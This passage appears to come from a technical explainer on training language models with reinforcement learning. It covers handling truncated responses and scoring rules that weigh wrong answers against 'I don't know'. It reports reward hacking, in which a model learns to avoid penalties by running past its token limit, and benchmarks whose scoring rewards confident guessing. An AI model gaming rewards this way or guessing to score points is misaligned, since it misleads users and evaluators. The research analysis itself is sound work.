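Truncated responses are the longest, so this averaging weakens their penalty the most. *DAPO* reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that averaging within each response failed to suppress them. It instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. If the five finished responses in the example have 4,000 tokens each and the three truncated ones 8,000, the truncated ones contain 55% of the tokens, though they make up only 37.5% of the responses. The Skywork training also weighted tokens equally, which may be one reason a score of 0 shortened its responses so much.

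Equal weighting added only one point to *DAPO*'s score, though it made training more stable. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it helped models that had only been pretrained, but that averaging within each response worked better on most datasets for a model already trained to follow instructions.

### Two ways to mask

*DAPO* argues that a penalty for truncation adds noise to training, because sound reasoning can lose points merely for its length. Its masking method, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the update. (Masking the runs of agents raises further problems, which "Training agents on runs that did not finish" covers.) The developer still has to decide whether truncated responses count in the group average. For a finished response, the two versions are

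$$A_i = R_i - \mu_{\text{finished}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_i = R_i - \mu_{\text{all}}$$

If the program removes truncated responses from the average, training depends only on how accurate the model is when it finishes. In the group of eight, a wrong answer gets −0.6 and a truncated response gets nothing, so the model can avoid the penalty on questions it would probably get wrong by never finishing.

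Keeping truncated responses in the average lowers it, which raises the advantages of the finished responses. In the example, those advantages add up to +1.125 instead of 0, so training still favours finishing. In a group with five right answers and three truncated responses, keeping the truncated ones in the average gives each right answer an advantage of +0.375. Removing them leaves every advantage at 0, so the model learns nothing from that group.

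Masking a truncated response, so that it produces no update, has the same effect as giving it an advantage of 0, which a response with exactly the average score would get. Masking therefore in effect treats the truncated response as if it would have scored about the average it is compared with. This may be reasonable for sound reasoning that needed another thousand tokens, but it is too generous for a response stuck in an endless loop.

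He et al. compared both masks with no mask, where truncated responses score 0, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an 8K limit and 16 responses per prompt. When truncated responses were removed from the average, the finished responses became more accurate, but a growing share of responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Masking truncated responses but keeping them in the average gave results between those of removal and no mask. All three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when tested with 32K tokens, but the unmasked one used its tokens more efficiently, so the final Skywork recipe has no mask.

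### Short limits and long limits

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested masking truncated responses at four token limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At 8K, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, masking them worked clearly better than giving them a negative score. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had nearly vanished at 24K. At 32K masking did worse, as shown by the test scores (in per cent) in the table, where LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

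| Test | Masked, tested at 32K | Penalised, tested at 32K | Masked, tested at 64K | Penalised, tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The AIME differences are small. The paper puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points between two models could easily be chance. The gap of about three points on LiveCodeBench v6 is stronger evidence. Both models in the table had already been trained with masking in earlier stages, so the experiment supports switching to a penalty late in training, but it can't show whether a penalty throughout would have done as well.

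*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the benefit of masking at 8K to the many truncated responses, whose negative scores would otherwise have added noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork model started with even more truncation at 8K and gained nothing from masking. The two projects used different starting models and training questions, and either difference could have affected the results.

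*Tricks or Traps?* also found substantial gains from masking at 8K and much smaller gains at 20K, using two versions of Qwen3-8B. At 20K the masked models wrote longer responses than the unmasked ones, as expected if exceeding the limit isn't penalized. At 8K they wrote shorter responses, which the lack of a penalty doesn't explain.

The same paper examined the truncated responses with a simple program that searched backwards from the cutoff and counted a response as endless repetition if it found enough repeated text. At 20K tokens, many of the truncated responses were repeating themselves or unable to stop, while at 8K more of them were long but sound reasoning. This fits the pattern in both papers, since a penalty would discourage good reasoning cut off by a short limit, while a mask at a long limit would mostly leave failures unpenalized.

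One result seems to point the other way. During training without a mask, endless repetition made up a growing share of the instruction-trained model's truncated responses, but with a mask the share fell and stayed low. The researchers suggest that masking helps the model learn when a response is really complete. However, because the share is measured only among truncated responses, it would also fall if masking led more responses without loops to run over the limit, so the result doesn't prove that loops became rarer.

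In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) mask a response at the token limit only if it is either correct or incomplete, if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and if a random draw selects it. Other responses at the limit keep their ordinary advantages, and masked ones still count in the group average. The repetition test may miss many loops. If it requires an exact match, it catches only loops whose length divides evenly into 128 tokens, so a 50-token loop would go undetected.

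On programming problems, masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then decline. The selective mask was more stable and reached higher final performance than either full masking or no masking. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the whole method at a 4K-token limit scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 35.9% for a version of DAPO. The method also changes the sampling temperature, so this gain can't be attributed to the mask alone.

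### Giving the response room to finish

Masking can also discard most of the data. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run that used a widely recommended setting to mask truncated responses. Many of the model's sound responses regularly hit the token limit, so the setting discarded most of each batch. Too few responses remained in each group for their scores to differ, the reward stopped improving, and nothing in the loss revealed the cause. The account gives no figures, but a calculation shows how this can happen.

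Suppose 70% of responses hit the limit and half of the others are right. If the program removes truncated responses, the model can learn from a group of eight only if the group contains both a right and a wrong answer, which happens about 51% of the time. If the truncated responses stay in the average, one right answer in the group is enough, and the chance rises to about 73%. Without truncation, it would be over 99%.

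Verma raised the limit to fix this. He also advises developers to track what share of the batch each such setting discards. A higher limit slows training, though, because the whole batch ordinarily waits for its longest response. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce this wait by generating long responses in segments. With a limit of 128K tokens and eight segments, the model writes up to 16K tokens per round. Finished responses go into training immediately, and unfinished ones continue in the next round. Only a response that reaches 128K is truncated. In a test with a 64K limit, four segments cut the time per training step from 1,240 to 601 seconds.

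The model changes between rounds, so different versions may write different parts of one response. Du and colleagues tried correcting for this in the update, but got better results by treating the whole response as if the current version had written it.

Another way to save computing time is to start with a short limit and raise it later, but the evidence on this conflicts. The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* model scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 after training at 8K and then 16K tokens, compared with 51.8% without the 8K stage. In the Skywork experiments, starting at 8K saved about 100 hours of training and reached the same final accuracy as starting at 16K. But Li, Huang and colleagues found that tight early limits made their models' outputs shorter and less varied, and that the models recovered little when the limit rose, especially after long training under the tight limit. They trained on programming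 problems, while the other two comparisons used mathematics, so the right schedule may depend on the task or the model.

A developer can also make the model answer at the limit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) stops reasoning at 2,048 tokens and appends a marker that prompts for an answer, so the verifier always has something to check. The answer then depends on how far the reasoning had got. In one of the paper's comparisons, 25.7% of one method's responses and 12.5% of the other's reached the limit, so the difference in their scores partly reflects how often each was cut off.

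## The price of a wrong answer against "I don't know"

A model that finishes within its token limit still has to choose between answering and abstaining. The opening example compared the average score for answering with the score for abstaining. The same comparison works for any set of scores and gives the exact chance of being right above which the model should answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer loses L. A system with a chance p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average if it answers, and a if it abstains. It should therefore answer when

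$$p - L(1-p) > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}$$

If abstaining earns 0, the correctness threshold is t = L/(1+L). An error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. A designer can get the same thresholds by awarding points for abstentions instead. Without an error penalty, the threshold equals a, the score for abstaining, so awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know" has the same effect on a system's choices as deducting 3 points for an error. Awarding 0.5 points for abstaining and deducting 1 for an error also gives a threshold of 0.75.

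C. K. Chow (1970) derived this rule long before language models, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold, which depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct recognition. With the scores above converted to costs, the threshold is (a + L)/(1 + L).

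Chow also studied how errors and rejections trade off. If a system's confidence estimates are accurate and its threshold for answering rises from 0.50 to 0.51, about half of the answers it newly withholds would have been right, so it loses about one right answer for each error it avoids. Near a threshold of 0.9, it loses about nine. A system that reduces its errors by abstaining will therefore almost always lose some right answers too, which lowers its accuracy.

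All this assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate. If a system estimates p at 90% but is right only 60% of the time, then at L = 3 its expected score per answer is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points by its own estimate, but its actual average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Abstaining would have been better, but a system relying on that estimate would answer.

### Correction for guessing

Examiners have long used a mild error penalty, called correction for guessing or formula scoring. On a question with k options, they deduct 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on five-option questions. A student who could rule out one option still gained an average of 0.25 − 0.75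 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 points by guessing among the other four. An error penalty of 3 is far stricter, because answering is then worthwhile only for someone more than 75% sure.

Many people abstain even when the odds favour answering. Katherine Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

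A corrected exam score therefore depends partly on how willing the test-taker is to guess. Language model scores have the same problem, and it can be large because some models answer almost everything while others often abstain.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, has no penalty for errors, so its threshold is 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the system believes about the question. Some plausible answer must have a small chance of being right, and even that is worth more than the 0 scored for abstaining. They argue that this helps to explain why language models still hallucinate, or produce confident, plausible falsehoods. When they asked three chatbots what "PGGB"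 stands for, each made up a different expansion.

Blind guesses earn points only on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. On tests with open answers, Ravikumar notes, a guess can be expected to earn points only if the model has at least some signal above noise. In practice, the model usually has some such signal.

Kalai and colleagues show how this distorts a comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They asked both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice, once as written and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The table gives percentages of all questions.

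| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. Its accuracy on the plain questions was lower because it abstained. Guessing raised its accuracy, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

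Most well-known benchmarks score this way. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests used by four leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software, a wrong fix and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures. The tenth test, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with errors. The grading instructions give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

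One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

The paper concludes that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. A developer who reduces errors by having a model abstain more often will see its accuracy fall on most leaderboards, and may drop the method. Better models won't remove the problem either, because some questions have answers no model could know, such as a person's unpublished birthday.

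### Stating the penalty in the question

A benchmark can deduct points for errors without stating the penalty to the model. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Without a stated penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be. As Kalai and colleagues point out, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1.

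They propose open rubrics, which are questions that state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. For example, an evaluator might state in the prompt that abstaining earns 75% credit, which makes answering worthwhile above a 75% chance of being right. The evaluator can ask the same questions with several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 0, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess, so a model's caution no longer lowers its accuracy.

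They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models from 2025 to test whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check for reducing hallucinations. In this check, the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

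| Model | L = 0, unstated | L = 1, unstated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers the score only in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy. GPT-5's scores in the first two columns imply that the check cut its wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. The check therefore raises GPT-5's score if the penalty for an error is more than about 7/30, or 0.23, of the credit for a right answer. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

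The second column shows that a penalty favours the check even if nobody tells the model about it. Stating the penalty mainly lets the model adjust its own behaviour. Just telling Grok 4 the rule raised its score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it gained from the check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

The small gains in the third column come from giving the model a second try, so they aren't evidence about abstention. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so the researchers replaced the check there with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

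Kalai and colleagues also ran the open-rubric test at L = 3 and L = 9. Without the check, all four models scored below 0, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The paper describes this as strong overconfidence. That may be only part of the explanation, since a model could judge its chances correctly and still fail to apply the rule in the prompt. Either way, these models could not be relied on to abstain when told that errors would be heavily penalized.

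The paper acknowledges several limits. Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. It could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, if the test's designers could agree on a suitable penalty for each question. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstention leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1847", which many users would find more helpful than a flat claim or an abstention. The experiment used each model's default settings, so it doesn't show which of the four models is best.

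Thomas Burns, a researcher at the German company Aleph Alpha, raised a different objection to the preprint of this work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that a threshold looks only at whether a model answers and ignores how it spreads its uncertainty. He imagines two models that each give 40% probability to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", which seems safer. His Distributional Correctness Score is, in its default form,

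$$(p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{wrong}})\,(1 - p_{\text{IDK}})$$

where each p is the total probability the model gives to that kind of reply. The first model scores about −0.19 and the second about +0.12. Burns applied the score to six fairly small models on 12 existing benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model came out negative.

The score describes a model more fully than accuracy does, but as an incentive it adds little to a penalty of 1. Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a chance q of being right, and puts probability k on "I don't know" and the rest on that answer. Its expected score is (2q − 1)(1 − k)², which is highest at k = 0 if q is above 0.5 and at k = 1 if q is below 0.5. A model that maximised the score would therefore put all its probability on an answer it thought 60% likely, and would abstain completely if it thought the answer 40% likely. Burns also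 derives this threshold of 0.5. Computing the score also requires the model's probability for every possible reply, which is easy to get for multiple-choice questions but hard for open ones.

### Six scores for the same answers

The choice of score can decide which system ranks first. For example, three hypothetical systems each face 100 questions. System A answers everything and gets 50 right. System B gets 45 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 40. System C always abstains.

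Let R, W and U be the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and n the total. Accuracy is R/n, the net score is R − W (L = 1), and the score at L = 3 is R − 3W. Three other measures are in use:

$$F = \frac{2R}{n + R + W} \qquad \text{c@1} = \frac{1}{n}\left(R + U\,\frac{R}{n}\right) \qquad H = \frac{W}{n - R}$$

F is the F-score that Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed with SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right, so it stays closer to the lower of the two. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) proposed c@1 in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*. It gives each abstention partial credit equal to the system's accuracy, as if the system would have got that share of the unanswered questions right. H is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a system did not answer correctly.

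| Score | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 0% | A |
| Net score (L = 1) | 0 | +30 | 0 | B |
| Score at L = 3 | −100 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| F-score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | B |
| c@1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 | B |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 27% | 0% | C |

Each system comes first on at least one score. When a score subtracts L points for each error, the winner depends only on L. System A is best if L is below 1/7, B is best between 1/7 and 3, and C is best above 3. Anyone who publishes a ranking has in effect chosen a penalty for errors, even if the score has no explicit one.

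B's score of 0 at L = 3 may also understate what B can do. Suppose B accurately judged that it had a 95% chance of being right on 30 of its answers and a 55% chance on the other 30. That gives 28.5 + 16.5 = 45 right answers on average, as before. If B had known that each error would lose 3 points, it could have given only the 30 surer answers and scored 28.5 − 3 × 1.5 = 24 on average. At L = 9, those 30 answers would still have scored 15. A grader who applies the penalty afterwards can't discover this, because B chose its answers without knowing about the penalty.

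The F-score and c@1 have no fixed threshold for answering. Under the F-score, a system gains by answering one more question if its chance of being right exceeds R/(n + R + W), which is half its current F-score. That threshold is 28% for system B. A weaker system that attempted 60 questions and got only 10 right would gain from any guess with a chance above about 6%. Under c@1 the thresholds are roughly 32% and 7%. Both scores therefore encourage weaker systems to guess more, the opposite of what most users would want, though they do at least give system C a score of zero.

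The hallucination rate has a different flaw. Answering a question instead of abstaining never lowers the rate, even if the answer is right. If B had answered one of its 40 unanswered questions and got it wrong, its rate would have risen from 27.3% to 29.1%. If it had got the question right, the rate would still have risen, to 27.8%, because its 15 errors would be divided by 54 questions instead of 55. A system can lower its rate only by turning wrong answers into right ones or into abstentions. The rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the system knows.

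### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, uses several of these scores together. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

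A second model then sorts the answers into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, in which partly right answers and abstentions both earn 0. If the correct figure is 24.8, for example, "25" counts as partly right, so an unsure model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by being vague. Hedging can also avoid it. In one of the grading examples, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then names two candidates, one of them correct, and the grader marks the answer as not attempted. The grader also treats refusals as not attempted, although some other benchmarks count them as wrong ("How refusals are scored" covers this).

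When the benchmark appeared, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would raise a system like A from 0 to 25 and leave C at 0. They also note that no model came close to always abstaining, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

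The first results showed that accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model answers wrongly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, with a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures give net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku scored higher with fewer than half as many correct answers.

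The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, scores are now far higher than in 2025. Before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

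Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice if the penalty for an error were less than about half the credit for a right answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon if it were more. At L = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

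A model similar to System C has appeared on the leaderboard too. On an earlier version of the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, with the next lowest at 12%. By the rate's definition, MiniCPM5-1B must have abstained or given a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

The company also combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. The index doesn't use the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the index in two parts: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. On a scale of 0 to 15 points, the three invented systems would get

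| System | From accuracy | From hallucination rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| C | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B wins clearly, as it does on the net score, but C, which never answers, ties with A, which gets half the questions right. The chance of being right above which another question is worth answering also depends on a system's record. For B, it is about 55%. For a system with 68 right answers and 22 errors in 100, roughly Fable 5.1's record, even a certain right answer would lower the score. Replacing one abstention with a right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.11 for the hallucination rate. The effect is tiny, and such a system would gain far more by correcting its errors, but a fixed error penalty wouldn't have this flaw.

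The 5% weight limits how much this affects the whole index. Several of the index's other benchmarks, including a revised version of HLE, still give credit only for correct work, so a wrong guess loses no points.

### When errors cost sixteen times as much

Some contests set the price of an error far higher. The entrants in SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, are programs that analyse other programs. For each one they must decide whether it always meets a given requirement, for example that it never reads memory it shouldn't. The contest awards these points:

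| Verdict | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (the program meets the requirement) | +2 | −32 |
| "Unsafe" (the program can violate it) | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | not applicable |

A wrong verdict loses 16 times as many points as a right one of the same kind earns. A tool should therefore report "safe" or "unsafe" only if it is more than 16/17 (about 94%) sure of that verdict, and otherwise report "unknown". A tool that was right in 90 of 100 "safe" verdicts would earn 180 points and lose 320, finishing below one that always reported "unknown".

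The heavy penalty for a wrong verdict makes sense for verification tools. Engineers want to rely on the result, and a false "safe" may lead them to stop looking for a dangerous bug. A false "unsafe" mostly wastes their time, and the contest deducts half as many points for it. The tools usually reach a verdict by constructing a proof or finding an execution that fails, so a wrong verdict tends to come from a flaw in the tool rather than an unlucky guess. The contest also awards points for a verdict only if it comes with evidence, called a witness, that other tools can confirm.

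A tool that runs out of time or memory gets 0, the same as for "unknown". Its developers therefore have no reason to make it guess as the limit approaches, whereas a language model can gain by guessing if an unfinished response scores the same as a wrong answer. The developers also have no reason to make the tool stop early on a problem it might still solve, since it loses no points by trying. Because the contest ranks tools by their total points, a tool that always reports "unknown" can't win as long as at least one competitor finishes above 0.

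## Training a model to abstain

Answering only when the chance of being correct is above t = L/(1+L) maximizes the expected score, provided the system can estimate that chance accurately. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn this policy. The model can end up always answering or always abstaining, even when the best policy is to abstain only some of the time.

### How ordinary training removes "I don't know"

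Right-or-wrong rewards give an abstention the same score as an error. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a needed number removed. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of such problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the trained model abstained at most 2% of the time.

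Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, found the same with factual questions. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG question set, let the model consult retrieved documents, and scored right answers 1 and everything else, including abstentions, −1. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, but abstentions fell from about 8% to almost none, and the model answered 39.5% wrongly.

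Abstention disappears under these rewards because its advantage is negative in a group with a right answer and zero in any other, so training sometimes makes it less likely and never makes it more likely. Wrong answers get the same negative advantages, but the model can't easily stop giving them without also giving up the right answers that training encourages.

### Three-valued rewards

The obvious fix is to score abstentions separately. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the Llama model's results on CRAG with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions.

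| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The model trained with the three-valued reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. It also abstained more on three question sets it hadn't trained on. On the hardest of these, MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, a slightly worse net score than if it had always abstained.

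Wei and colleagues also tried scoring abstentions at −0.5 and +0.5, which moves the threshold for answering to 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. The net score was 30.8 with −0.5, 37.2 with 0 and 34.7 with +0.5, and they conclude that 0 works best. However, the net score also gives 0 points for an abstention and deducts 1 for an error, so it favours the model trained on those values. If the test gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the one trained with 0 by about 51.6 to 49.2.

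Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the abstention score at 0 and varied the error penalty L, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver uses the characters' statements about each other to work out who is lying. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. At L = 20, it abstained on everything.

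A response that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens received half the penalty for a wrong answer. With the error penalty L set to 10, an unfinished response lost 5 points and an abstention lost none, so a model running short of tokens did best to abstain.

The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Going from no penalty to L = 1 cut errors from 11.4% to 6.25% and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. At L = 10, errors fell further to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Moving from L = 1 to L = 10 lost about seven right answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

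Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. It abstained more as the penalty rose, but the effect was weak, and it didn't match the models trained for one penalty each.

The L = 1 puzzle model sometimes abstained on puzzles it could solve. When the researchers asked it again each time it abstained, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its "I don't know" often meant that one line of reasoning had failed and another attempt might succeed.

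In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues instead kept the score for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the score for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention score | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
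|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump in Granite's abstentions is much too large to be chance. Scoring "I don't know" as 0 had a mild effect on Qwen but made Granite abstain on almost every question.

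Training can also fail by producing a model that never abstains. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of MATH problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions for the reward to act on, and after training the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention score of −0.5, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

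### What counts as neutral in a group

An abstention always scores 0 under the three-valued reward, but GRPO compares it with the average of its group. Suppose one of eight responses is an abstention. If five of the others are wrong and two abstain, the group average is −5/8, and each abstention gets an advantage of +0.625. If six of the others are right and one is wrong, the average is +5/8 and the abstention gets −0.625. (Both figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With it, they become about +1.29 and −0.90.)

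An abstention score is therefore neutral only if it equals the group's average, which changes from question to question and during training. This isn't a flaw in itself. With scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the average is negative exactly when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and abstaining is then the better choice. For example, a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions averages −0.5, so training encourages the abstentions. *TruthRL* is therefore not quite correct in describing groups with at least one right answer as discouraging abstention.

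If the model could learn each question separately, these pushes would lead it to answer the questions it usually gets right and abstain on the rest. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so encouraging "I don't know" on a hard question also makes it a little more likely on easy ones.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model gets many hard questions early in training. Among the groups of responses that affect abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Under a three-valued reward, these groups train the model to abstain. The model quickly abstained more and, in some runs, ended up abstaining on everything. Once a group contains only abstentions, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't teach the model to answer again. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

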